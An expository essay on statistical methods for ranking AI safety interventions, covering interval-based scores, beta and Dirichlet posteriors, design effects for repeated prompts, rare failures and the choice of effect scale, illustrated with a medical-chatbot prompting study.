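A made-up example shows how the penalty for small samples applies to AI. Intervention A lowers the failure rate from 30 to 18 percent in a test with 100 runs per arm, and intervention B lowers it from 30 to 21 percent in a test with 10,000 runs per arm. The intervals below assume independent runs and a prior that treats every failure rate as equally plausible.

| | Runs per arm | Observed difference | 95% interval | Least bound |
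|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −40% | −64% to −0.4% | 0.4% |
| B | 10,000 | −30% | −33% to −27% | 27% |

A removed more of the failures, but its score is almost zero. One more failure in its treated arm would make the score exactly zero. With one-tailed bounds, A would score about 8 percent, still far below B.

Suppose A's developers repeat the test with more runs and observe the same failure rates. A's score would match B's at about 650 runs per arm, pass it at 1,000 with just under 30 percent, and reach 37 percent at 10,000, even though the intervention has not changed.

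A ranking by the end of the interval nearest zero partly reflects who could afford more runs, because a larger sample usually narrows the interval. A run of an AI model often costs very little, and a large developer can pay for thousands where an academic group pays for a hundred. In biomedical research, large samples cost so much that few laboratories could raise their rank by paying for more data.

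As the number of runs grows, the least bound approaches the relative difference being measured, so extra runs can remove the penalty but can't turn a small effect into a large one. This makes the least bound safer than a p-value. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, warns that with enough random seeds any non-zero difference becomes "significant". With a million runs per arm, an intervention that lowers failures from 30 to 29 percent would reach significance, but its least bound would be only about 3 percent. The guide also recommends reporting the absolute effect before the relative one. Contra-analysis reports only the relative effect, so a reader of the chart can't tell whether a 27 percent reduction prevented nine failures in a hundred or nine in a million.

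Corliss and colleagues would accept A's low score. They consider any single study's result unreliable, even when it is statistically significant, and they want results at the edge of significance to rank low because these are less likely to replicate. For example, they compare two mouse experiments with observed reductions of 27 and 29 percent. The least bound is between 3 and 4 percent for the first and about 13 percent for the second.

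There is evidence that published results from small samples deserve suspicion. *Publication bias in psychology* found a rank correlation of −0.55 between sample size and reported effect size for studies' main findings, meaning that smaller samples tended to go with larger effects. We would expect this if small studies were published mainly when they happened to find large effects. The correlation was −0.37 for effects picked at random from the papers, and the data did not convincingly show that the two correlations differ. Researchers may also plan larger samples when they expect smaller effects, which would produce the same pattern without any bias.

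So the caution is justified when judging what a study has established, but it is a poor guide to which intervention to work on next. A's interval extends to about 61 percent, so its effect could be anything from nearly nothing to more than B could plausibly achieve. That gives a funder reason to pay for a few hundred more runs. A chart showing both ends of the interval would let the funder see this, whereas a list ranked by the end nearest zero puts A next to interventions that thorough tests have shown to be useless.

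### Probabilities and ranges of ranks

One alternative is to ask directly how likely it is that A is better than B. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, do this for language models that answer mathematics problems. They rank the models by estimated score and compute the uncertainty separately. For two models with estimates μ₁ and μ₂ and posterior standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, they calculate

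z = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

and convert z into the probability that the observed order is right. A z of zero gives 50 percent, and a z of 1.645 gives 95 percent.

The same idea works for relative differences, without assuming a normal distribution. The Monte Carlo calculation already produces thousands of draws for each intervention, so we can pair them and count how often A's reduction is larger than B's. In the example above, A's is larger in about 70 percent of pairs, even though the least bound ranks B far ahead. A buyer who needs a dependable reduction today has good reason to prefer B, but one who wants the intervention that probably has the larger effect should prefer A.

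Hariri and colleagues also advise against declaring a winner when the intervals overlap. B's interval lies entirely within A's, so this comparison has no winner. The rule is stricter than it looks, because when two 95 percent intervals of the same width just touch, the probability that the observed order is right is already about 99.7 percent. A team that has to choose between safeguards this week may accept a much lower probability.

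Pairwise probabilities become unwieldy with dozens of interventions. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) gives each competitor a range of ranks instead. It tests every competitor against every other and corrects for the number of tests. If a competitor in a field of seven is significantly better than four others and significantly worse than none, its rank lies between first and third.

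Applied to the seven cholesterol interventions that passed, using t tests on the logarithms of the ratios and ignoring the corrections within studies, their procedure gives the following:

| Intervention | Place by uncorrected least bound | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Plasmid | 1 | 1–3 |
| Palm vitamin E | 2 | 1–3 |
| PCSK9 antibody | 3 | 1–7 |
| Silencing of Angptl3 | 4 | 3–7 |
| Isoflavone diet | 5 | 3–7 |
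| Deletion of the reelin gene | 6 | 3–7 |
| Deletion of the PAI-1 gene | 7 | 3–7 |

The data support a leading group of two interventions and a second group of four. The seventh, an antibody, could rank anywhere. The order within each group is mostly noise. A numbered list from one to seven and the fourfold spread of scores both hide this.

A common shortcut for computing these ranges is to resample the data many times and record how each competitor's rank varies. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, ranges built this way contained the true ranks only about 66 percent of the time when some competitors were tied, compared with 98 percent for their own method. Ties or near ties are likely among safety interventions that work in similar ways.

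Neuhof and Benjamini also predict how each model would rank on a new task. To do this, they need every model's results on every task, and they assume that the new task comes from the same population as the old ones. A contra-analysis chart usually has one test per intervention, so it can't support such a prediction. Its rank ranges and least bounds describe uncertainty about the tests that people ran.

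### The luckiest of many

The more interventions compete, the more likely it is that the winner was lucky. Suppose 20 interventions have no effect at all, and independent teams test each of them. Each has roughly a 2.5 percent chance that its whole interval falls below zero. The chance that at least one of them earns a positive score as a reduction is

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40

With 60 useless interventions it is about 78 percent. Without a correction across the chart, nothing in the ranking warns the reader about this.

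Luck also inflates the results of interventions that do work. If 20 interventions each lower the failure rate from 30 to 21 percent, a 30 percent reduction, and each is tested with 100 runs per arm, the best observed reduction will typically be around 55 percent, nearly twice the true value. Scoring by the end of the interval nearest zero helps here, because the top intervention would score a little over 20 percent, below the true 30 percent. But each intervention still has a 2.5 percent chance of scoring above its true effect, and those that do tend to rank at the top.

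A posterior distribution needs no correction if the prior fairly describes the interventions being compared, since the posterior already takes account of everything in the data. The flat prior in contra-analysis doesn't describe them fairly, because it treats enormous effects as being as plausible as modest ones. If most safety interventions have modest effects, an estimate of −55 percent from 100 runs probably overstates the true effect, and a flat prior doesn't allow for that. Rank ranges don't remove the problem either. Neuhof and Benjamini point out that the guarantee for each individual range isn't enough to justify picking a winner after looking at the ranking.

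The simplest remedy is to retest the top-ranked interventions in fresh runs, on new prompts of the same kind. The luck that helped an intervention reach the top of the first chart does not affect the new results. Laboratories that work with mice seldom have the resources to repeat their best experiments before deciding what to pursue, but an AI developer with access to the model and the intervention may need no more than an afternoon of computing to retest the top three.

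## Adapting the calculation to failure rates

The calculation for study 17 assumed normally distributed measurements, which suits cholesterol levels, but most AI safety tests record only whether each run failed. A normal model fits such data badly when failures are rare, and it can produce negative failure rates, just as it produced negative areas of plaque. We can avoid this by replacing the two normal models with beta distributions, which lie entirely between 0 and 1. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

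Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend beta posteriors for AI evaluations with fewer than a few hundred test items. With S failures in N independent runs, and a prior that treats every rate as equally plausible, the posterior is

failure rate ~ Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S)

For the email assistant, this gives Beta(61, 141) without the filter and Beta(25, 177) with it. Repeating the Monte Carlo calculation with these distributions gives the filter's interval of −74 to −39 percent. Bowyer and colleagues use their draws to compute the difference between two rates and the odds ratio, but the same draws can also give the relative difference.

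The denominator can no longer be negative, but in some draws it can still be tiny. For example, if the assistant fails on none of 200 emails in the control arm and two of 200 in the treated arm, the interval runs from about −59 to +11,600 percent.

Small baselines also widen the intervals for reductions. If failures fall from four in 200 to one in 200, the observed change is −75 percent, but the interval runs from roughly −95 to +80 percent. Because a reduction can't exceed 100 percent, a small baseline mostly stretches the upper end of the interval, which sets the least bound. An intervention tested against a very small baseline will therefore usually score zero, even if it works well.

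### Pairing in a clinical prompting study

A July 2026 study of medical chatbots has enough failures to avoid this problem. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether a prompt could stop models from giving confident medical answers without enough information. The prompt told the model to list the evidence it had and the evidence it lacked, decide whether that evidence was enough, and avoid a definitive diagnosis or treatment if it wasn't. The control prompt only asked for an accurate and safe answer.

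Four models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) each answered the same 300 items under both prompts, for a total of 1,200 pairs of answers. About half the items were questions from practising physicians, most with relevant details removed. The rest came from two public sets of health conversations and diagnostic cases. A fifth model, GPT-5.4-nano, graded an answer as a failure if it gave a definitive recommendation based on insufficient or contradictory information without stating uncertainty or asking for the missing information.

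Failures fell from 592 to 296, or from 49.3 to 24.7 percent, a relative difference of exactly −50 percent. This figure pools results from four models that responded very differently, and a second grader found a much smaller absolute reduction.

If we treat the two arms as independent, the beta posteriors give an interval of about −55 to −44 percent. But the arms share their items, and an item that trips a model under one prompt is more likely to trip it under the other. The paired counts show this:

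| | Unsafe with evidence prompt | Safe with evidence prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe with standard prompt | 244 | 348 |
| Safe with standard prompt | 52 | 556 |

The 348 and 52 are the *discordant* pairs, in which only one of the two answers failed. Call the true probabilities of the four cells a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. The control rate is a + b and the treated rate is a + c, so

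relative difference = (c − b) / (a + b)

A Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes, describes the uncertainty about all four probabilities at once. Adding one to each count applies a flat prior, and draws from the resulting distribution give an interval of about −54 to −45 percent. The estimate is unchanged, but the interval is as narrow as one from about 1,800 unpaired answers per arm.

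Many papers report only the two totals. A reader can then use the interval that assumes independence, which is too wide if outcomes in the two arms are positively correlated. Bowyer and colleagues expect a positive correlation when tests reuse the same questions.

The paired interval still treats the 1,200 pairs as independent, although they come from only 300 items. Afrasyab's published interval for the absolute difference, 21.8 to 27.7 percentage points, is almost exactly what 1,200 independent pairs would give. If each item's results had a correlation of 0.2 across the four models, the interval for the relative difference would widen to about −56 to −44 percent, which would eliminate the precision gained by pairing.

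The verdicts within each pair are also partly random. Afrasyab ran 40 of the items five times on two cheaper models, and the grader's verdict was the same all five times in only 68 percent of cases. In the 52 pairs where only the evidence prompt failed, some answers would have changed on a second run with the same prompt, so these pairs don't show that the prompt did harm 52 times.

The choice of control arm matters more than the choice of interval here. On a subset of 120 items, Afrasyab also tried a neutral prompt, which had the same headings as the evidence prompt but no instruction to hold back. The failure rates were 46.7 percent with the standard prompt, 37.7 percent with the neutral prompt and 22.9 percent with the evidence prompt. The evidence prompt cut failures by 51 percent relative to the standard prompt but by only 39 percent relative to the neutral one. A contra-analysis chart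 could show either number as the effect of the evidence prompt.

### Repeated samples from one prompt

Running each prompt several times is a natural response to this randomness, but ten runs of one prompt tell us less than one run each of ten prompts. The *intraclass correlation*, r, measures how alike the repeated runs are. It is the share of the variance that lies between prompts rather than between runs of the same prompt. With m runs per prompt, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

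design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of runs by this factor gives the number of independent runs that would carry the same information. With 100 prompts, ten samples each and a correlation of r = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 182 independent runs. Taking more samples per prompt hardly helps, because each prompt can contribute at most as much information as 1/r = 2 independent runs, which limits the 100 prompts to the equivalent of 200.

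Losses of this size occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention particular individuals, used 2,400 runs, an average of 20 per prompt. The correlation within prompts was only 0.258, but it produced a design effect of 5.90, so the sample was equivalent to 407 independent runs.

For a contra-analysis, the simplest correction is to divide both the failures and the runs by the design effect before computing the beta posteriors. Suppose an email filter lowers failures from 300 to 120 in 1,000 runs, with ten runs for each of 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same prompt. Without the correction, the interval for the relative change in failures is about −67 to −51 percent. Dividing by the design effect of 5.5 reduces the counts to 54.5 and 21.8 out of 181.8. The interval widens to about −75 to −37 percent, so the least bound falls from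 51 to 37 percent.

That correction suits arms with different prompts. If both arms use the same prompts, differences between prompts partly cancel, and applying the design effect to each arm separately overcorrects. *Who Gets Named* compared models that had all answered the same prompts, so it used the design effect only for comparisons between groups of prompts. It computed the effect within each group so that a real difference between the groups wouldn't count as variation among prompts. For a before-and-after comparison on shared prompts, *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies the formula to the paired differences instead.

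Different prompts can also be near copies of one another. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematics problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. A safety test built by rewording a few jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) has the same structure, so its effective sample size is closer to the number of jailbreaks than to the number of rewordings.

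Qiu's ratio is even larger than the textbook formula allows, since ten variants per template can increase the standard deviation by a factor of at most √10, or about 3.2. GSM-Symbolic has only 100 templates, so a test that uses all of them has no sampling error from the choice of templates. A failure rate is therefore ambiguous unless we say which questions it covers. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For the fixed set, differences between prompts are not a source of error, and more runs per prompt can make the estimate as precise as we like. A company that installs an email filter cares about emails it hasn't written yet, so it needs the wider interval that accounts for differences between prompts.

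The wider interval can span 25 to 30 percentage points. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, reported 95 percent intervals of that width for measures of repeated success on a mathematics competition with 30 tasks and five attempts at each. They used a model that estimates how success rates vary from task to task.

The same arithmetic applies to graders. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times on a benchmark called VerifyBench. A model's repeated ratings had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, so ten of them carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Having the same model grade an answer again therefore adds little information to the first grade.

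### Zero counts and rare failures

The textbook standard error for a failure rate p is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is zero when a test finds no failures. The resulting interval has no width, which wrongly implies that even 20 runs without a failure prove the model never fails. Bowyer and colleagues found milder errors in small tests generally. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95 percent intervals of this kind contained the true rate 92.5 percent of the time.

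A beta posterior never collapses like this. After 520 clean runs, the flat prior gives a 95 percent probability that the failure rate is below about 0.6 percent. This bound is reassuring if failures normally occur in one run out of 20, but not if you are worried about a failure that occurs in one run out of 1,000.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result is worth. The number 520 is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If the true failure rate is 0.1 percent, the chance of a clean result on 520 independent prompts is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59 percent. If it is 0.05 percent, the chance is 77 percent. The ratio of the two is the *likelihood ratio*, the factor by which the result should change the odds between the two rates:

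(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

Someone who started at even odds would end with a 44 percent probability for the higher rate, so the clean result barely separates the two rates. Yet a fall from 0.1 to 0.05 percent is a relative difference of −50 percent, the same as in the clinical study. Even if the baseline is known exactly, a clean treated arm of this size therefore can't show whether an intervention halves a rare failure rate or does nothing. A single failure would be somewhat more informative, with a likelihood ratio of 1.54 in favour of the higher rate.

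The number of clean prompts needed to tell two failure rates apart depends heavily on the rates. Kaur calculates that, when comparing 1 percent with 0.5 percent, 138 clean prompts shift the odds by a factor of two in favor of the lower rate, and 458 shift them by a factor of ten. Comparing 0.1 percent with 0.05 percent takes about ten times as many prompts for the same shifts.

Kaur also points out that evaluators can get evidence from fewer prompts by using a test that unsafe models usually fail and safe ones usually pass. If an attack succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, one failed attack provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1 percent case. However, such a test measures the failure rate under a strong attack, not in ordinary use, and an intervention may reduce one much more than the other.

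Rare failures also make it harder to decide when to stop testing. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a UK AISI tool that stops sampling once a credible interval is narrow enough, for example five percentage points wide. When the measured rate is below 1 percent, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so that it doesn't stop before a rare event has had a chance to appear. Ranking by relative difference needs even more caution, because an interval from 0.1 to 2 percent is narrow in percentage points but its upper end is 20 times its lower end. A baseline that uncertain makes any relative difference close to meaningless.

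### What the prior does when the treated arm is clean

If the treated arm has no failures, the observed difference is −100 percent regardless of the arm's size. The prior then has a large influence on the score, because the data show only that the treated rate is low, and the prior helps determine how low.

The table shows the least bound for two tests with 100 runs per arm. Failures fall from ten to zero in one test and from two to zero in the other. Each row applies one prior to both arms, and all three priors could be described as uninformative.

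| Prior for each rate | Failures fall from 10 to 0 | Failures fall from 2 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 61% | 0% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 73% | 0% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | over 99% | 97% |

The weakest prior can produce an overconfident estimate, as the last row shows. Beta(0.01, 0.01) adds only a hundredth of a failure to the data, but it puts most of its probability extremely close to 0 and 1. After a test with no failures, the estimated failure rate is practically zero, so an intervention that prevented two failures looks nearly perfect.

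Beta(1, 1), the flat prior, is the safest of the three for a ranking, though it isn't neutral about the relative difference. It treats both rates as equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which implies a 25 percent prior probability that the intervention at least halves the failure rate. That seems generous for safety interventions in general. The choice of prior has little effect on the result of the clinical study, which has hundreds of failures in each arm, but a large effect in a test with two failures.

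Bowyer and colleagues prefer the flat prior because, like Corliss and colleagues, they want the intervals to reflect only the data. They add that an informative prior needs reliable background knowledge, which evaluators seldom have, and that choosing one can look arbitrary. A simulation in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) inadvertently supports them. Model B is slightly better than model A, but the bootstrap interval for the difference includes zero, while a Bayesian interval with an informative prior correctly favours B. That prior was centred on success rates of 52.5 percent for B and 50 percent for A, with the weight of about 4,000 earlier answers per task, so much of the result came from the prior.

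Even a weak prior can distort an average if an analyst applies it separately to many prompts. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, give each prompt its own beta posterior, with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior when they measure refusals. This works well for questions about individual prompts, such as which harmful request a model is least likely to refuse, but it overstates the average failure rate when prompts almost never fail. After ten runs without a failure, the posterior mean for one prompt is 0.5/11, or 4.5 percent, because the prior adds half a failure to each prompt. With 100 such prompts, the average is also 4.5 percent, and its interval excludes everything below 3 percent, although none of the 1,000 runs failed. Analysts can avoid this by pooling the runs and correcting for the design effect, or by using a multilevel model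 that estimates from the data how much prompts differ.

### Bayesian and frequentist advice

Recent guides to small AI evaluations disagree about whether to use Bayesian methods. Bowyer and colleagues accept either approach for a single failure rate, where the frequentist Wilson interval did about as well as the Bayesian beta posterior. They favour Bayesian methods for comparisons and clustered questions. When they simulated clustered questions, only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size, and they knew of no readily available frequentist method designed for such data. Pilditch's tool is also Bayesian.

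Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, takes a frequentist approach. The paper introduces evalstats, a software package that picks a statistical method to suit the data, based on simulations of tests with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo finds Bayesian methods appealing, partly because people already read confidence intervals as if they were posterior probabilities, but does not adopt them throughout because priors can be hard for users to construct, some of the Bayesian intervals in the simulations were wider than necessary, many Bayesian methods need heavy computation, and some of the intended audience expects frequentist output.

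Most of these reasons matter little for this calculation. Drawing from two beta distributions takes a fraction of a second, and nobody has to construct a prior, because the chart uses the same flat one for every study. The audience's expectations matter more for a journal article than for a company choosing a filter. The remaining concern is how well the intervals perform, and Arawjo has evidence about that. For paired yes/no data, a frequentist interval by the statisticians Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, which deteriorated beyond about 125 items. That method draws 10,000 candidate answers from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the data, so it probably deteriorates because few candidates fit when the test is large. The Dirichlet calculation for the clinical study doesn't have this weakness, because it draws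 directly from the posterior.

Both camps recommend the Wilson interval for a single rate and warn against the bootstrap for small samples. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, which compared eight prompts on 20 items, ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true difference between two prompts only 88 percent of the time instead of the intended 95. The camps' methods also overlap. One of the intervals that evalstats uses by default, for ratings on a short scale, is Bayesian, though Arawjo calls it a confidence interval for simplicity.

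Contra-analysis ranks by relative difference, but the Bonett–Price interval estimates the difference between two paired rates in percentage points. Dividing its endpoints by the observed baseline would repeat the shortcut of treating the control mean as exact. A frequentist therefore needs an interval designed for a ratio of paired rates, whereas the Bayesian calculation gets both the absolute and the relative difference from the same draws.

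## How the baseline and the choice of scale change the order

Absolute differences, relative differences, odds ratios and other effect measures often rank interventions differently. For some kinds of score, a relative difference is meaningless.

### Percentages need a true zero

A percentage change is only meaningful on a scale where zero stands for none of the quantity. A drop from 20 °C to 10 °C is 50 percent in Celsius but 26 percent in Fahrenheit, where it runs from 68 to 50 degrees. Zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water, so a day at 10 °C isn't half as hot as a day at 20 °C. Percentage changes are meaningful for cholesterol levels and failure rates, because zero means no cholesterol or no failures.

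Graders' scores often lack a true zero, so the relative difference depends on how the scale is numbered. Suppose a grader rates the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 10, and an intervention lowers the average from 4 to 2. The relative difference is −50 percent. If the developers had numbered the same ten levels from 0 to 9, the average would have fallen from 3 to 1, which is −67 percent. The percentages differ because the 1–10 scale adds 1 to both averages, which leaves the difference between them at 2 but raises the baseline it is divided by.

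Renumbering can even reverse a ranking:

| Intervention | Scored 1–10 | Relative difference | Scored 0–9 | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 → 4 | −50% | 7 → 3 | −57% |
| B | 3 → 1.6 | −47% | 2 → 0.6 | −70% |

The handbook of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, sets two conditions for comparing ratios of means (the relative difference plus one). The measurements must always be positive, and different scales must have comparable lower limits. On a scale from 20 to 30, for example, even a perfect treatment can't lower the score by more than a third, which is a ratio of 0.67. The 1–10 scale has a milder version of this problem. If the average starts at 2, an intervention that removes all the harm only halves the score.

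Starting the scale at zero fixes the lower limit, but a percentage change also assumes that a 6 is twice as harmful as a 3. According to Cochrane's training slides, many scales only give an order, though analysts often treat them as continuous. A rubric might score a rude answer 3 and working instructions for a weapon 9, but the ratio of those scores doesn't measure how much worse the second is. It is usually safer to choose a meaningful threshold, such as 7, before seeing the results and measure the share of answers that reach it. This gives a failure rate with a true zero, but it ignores any change that doesn't cross that threshold.

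Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons, have no true zero either. Suppose graders repeatedly pick the more harmful of two models' answers, and an intervention lowers a model's rating from 1200 to 1100, a fall of 8 percent. If the organisers had started all ratings 1000 points lower, the same intervention would lower the rating from 200 to 100, a fall of 50 percent. Only the 100-point difference is meaningful. Under the usual Elo formula, it means graders would pick the old version as more harmful in about 64 percent of direct comparisons. Even two harmless models can have different ratings, because graders have to pick one each time.

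Composite indices combine several measurements into one number. Some set the average model's score at zero, so an intervention that moves a model from 0.2 to −0.1 appears to lower its score by 150 percent. An index that averages failure rates has a true zero, but the largest rate dominates it. Suppose jailbreaks succeed against a chatbot in 40 percent of tests and it leaks personal data in 2 percent, for an average of 21 percent. An intervention that stops every leak lowers the index by only 5 percent, while one that halves the jailbreaks lowers it by 48 percent. It is better to rank interventions on a separate chart for each failure rate.

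### One prompt, four models

The clinical prompting study avoids these problems because its grader gave yes/no verdicts, but the size of its evidence prompt's effect still depends on the scale. Afrasyab reports the share of unsafe answers for each model. The other measures in the table are calculated from those rates.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Absolute difference | Change in unsafe answers | Change in safe answers | Odds ratio |
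|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% → 15.3% | −43.0 points | −74% | +103% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% → 50.7% | −30.0 points | −37% | +155% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% → 27.0% | −19.3 points | −42% | +36% | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% → 5.7% | −6.3 points | −53% | +7% | 0.44 |

The odds of failure are the number of unsafe answers divided by the number of safe ones. The *odds ratio* is the odds with the evidence prompt divided by the odds with the standard prompt, so a smaller ratio means a stronger effect.

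Gemini comes last if we count unsafe answers and first if we count safe ones. The prompt changed its totals by 90 answers out of 300, from 242 unsafe and 58 safe to 152 unsafe and 148 safe. Those 90 answers are 37 percent of 242 but 155 percent of 58. In general, if an intervention turns D of N answers from unsafe to safe, and C answers were unsafe at the start, then

relative fall in unsafe answers = D / C

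relative rise in safe answers = D / (N − C)

If two models gain the same number of safe answers on the same test, the one that started with more unsafe answers shows a smaller relative drop in unsafe answers and a larger relative rise in safe ones. Grok could not have ranked first by relative rise in safe answers, because it started with 264 safe answers out of 300, and even a prompt that made every answer safe would have raised that count by only about 14 percent.

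Ranking by absolute difference also gives a different order from ranking by relative fall, because the absolute difference is the relative fall multiplied by the baseline. Grok's relative fall is 1.4 times Gemini's, but Gemini's baseline is 6.7 times Grok's, so Gemini's fall in percentage points is much larger. More generally, Norton, Miller and colleagues prove in *Rank Reversal in Indirect Comparisons* that ranking treatments from separate trials by risk ratio, risk difference or odds ratio can give very different orders.

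The ambiguity also affects how people describe results in words. Afrasyab calls Gemini's safety gain "small", which fits its relative fall, but its absolute difference is the second largest of the four.

Ranking by the lower bound of the interval for each relative reduction changes the order again. If we treat the two arms as independent, the lower bounds are about 65 percent for Claude, 29 percent for Gemini, 27 percent for GPT-5.5 and 18 percent for Grok. Grok drops from second place to last because its control arm had only 36 unsafe answers, compared with Gemini's 242, and a smaller baseline count widens the interval.

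The baseline also affects averages across models. In the study's overall reduction of 50 percent, Gemini counts nearly seven times as much as Grok because it gave nearly seven times as many unsafe answers under the standard prompt.

### Counting failures or successes

*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) revives an argument that the biostatistician Mindel Sheps made in a 1958 paper of the same title. Sheps recommended counting the bad outcomes when a treatment lowers risk and the good outcomes when it raises risk.

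The reason has to do with how treatments work. Suppose an email filter catches 60 percent of hidden instructions, and that whether it catches one has nothing to do with whether the assistant would have obeyed it. Suppose also that the filter never causes a failure. If q is the share that the filter catches, then

treated failure rate = baseline × (1 − q)

relative difference = −q

An intervention that removes 60 percent of failures (q = 0.6) lowers the failure rate from 30 to 12 percent in one test and from 5 to 2 percent in another. The relative difference is −60 percent in both tests, but the absolute difference is 18 percentage points in the first and 3 in the second.

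Suppose that extra training makes a model fail on 5 percent of the requests it would otherwise have handled safely. A failure rate of 2 percent rises to 6.9 percent, and a rate of 40 percent rises to 43 percent. The failure rate grows by 245 percent in the first case and 7.5 percent in the second, although the model loses 5 percent of its safe answers in both.

Huitfeldt and colleagues call the assumptions behind this argument strong, and AI interventions can easily violate them. A filter might mostly catch clumsy instructions that the assistant would have ignored anyway. In the clinical study, only the answer given with the evidence prompt was unsafe in 52 pairs, and the prompt may have caused some of those failures.

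The Cochrane handbook cites evidence from medical trials that supports Sheps. When a treatment aims to prevent a bad outcome, risk ratios for that outcome vary less between studies than risk ratios for avoiding it. But the handbook also gives a rule of thumb, which is to count whichever outcome is less common. That would mean counting unsafe answers for Grok and safe ones for Gemini. A chart can't mix the two, so a ranking of interventions that lower failure rates should count failures throughout. Counting failures also gives every test the same limit, since a perfect intervention scores −100 percent whatever the baseline.

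### Carrying an effect to another baseline

Huitfeldt and colleagues think a scale should above all be stable, meaning that an effect measured in one group predicts the effect in another. Doctors rely on this when they apply a trial's result to a patient whose risk differs from the participants'. Cochrane's handbook tells them to multiply the patient's own risk by the trial's relative risk (Huitfeldt 2022, *Mindel C. Sheps*).

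The next table is a small test of this idea. It uses the prompt's effect on Gemini, measured on each scale, to predict the share of unsafe answers that the other three models give.

| Model | Baseline | From absolute difference | From fall in unsafe answers | From rise in safe answers | From odds ratio | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 28.3% | 36.6% | −6.3% | 25.6% | 15.3% |
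| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 16.3% | 29.1% | −36.9% | 17.5% | 27.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | −18.0% | 7.5% | −124.6% | 3.2% | 5.7% |

Four of the predictions are negative, which is impossible for a failure rate. The relative fall and the odds ratio can't produce negative predictions here. The relative fall comes closest for GPT-5.5 and Grok, and the odds ratio for Claude, though it still misses by ten points.

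This is weak evidence for the relative fall, because the result depends on which model we start from. Predictions based on Claude's effect are all too low on both scales. Claude responded more strongly to the prompt than the other models did, and no choice of scale can remove that difference. Afrasyab's statistical test, which used odds ratios, also rejected the hypothesis that the effect was the same in all four models.

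### What absolute differences and odds ratios are good for

A hospital that already uses one of these models should care most about the absolute difference. On questions like those in the study, the evidence prompt would prevent about 300 unsafe answers per 1,000 responses from Gemini but only 63 per 1,000 from Grok. Cochrane similarly notes that a risk ratio of 0.75 could describe a fall in risk from 80 to 60 percent or from 4 to 3 percent. The absolute difference can also be calculated when the control arm has no failures, whereas the ratio would require dividing by zero.

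Absolute differences also make it easier to weigh benefits against harms. Afrasyab tested the prompt on 330 cases that contained enough information for a diagnosis. The share of correct diagnoses fell by 2 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and by 58 points for Gemini, from 75 to 17 percent. Afrasyab treats these figures as provisional because a single AI grader produced them. Even so, a reader can compare the loss of 58 points on answerable cases with the gain of 30 points in the main test, which a relative fall of 37 percent wouldn't allow. The comparison suggests that the prompt may do Gemini more harm than good.

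An absolute difference can't exceed the baseline, which was only 12 percent for Grok, so a chart of absolute differences partly ranks the tests by how hard they are. *The Least Difference in Means*, by Corliss and colleagues, defines a version of the least bound for absolute differences. This version suits interventions that share a test and a baseline.

The odds ratio describes the same effect whether we count failures or successes. If we count safe answers instead of unsafe ones, Gemini's odds ratio inverts from 0.25 to 4.1, and the order of the models stays the same. Applying an odds ratio to a baseline rate also never gives a result below 0 or above 100 percent.

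*The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* argues that the odds ratio should replace the relative risk in clinical research, and that researchers should then convert the final result back into risks so that people can interpret it. Xiao and colleagues (2021) examined how both measures vary with baseline risk in 20,198 Cochrane meta-analyses and rejected the claim that the odds ratio is portable. They call the reasoning circular, because it assumes a model in which the odds ratio is constant and then finds that it is. Nobody seems to have done a similar survey for AI safety interventions.

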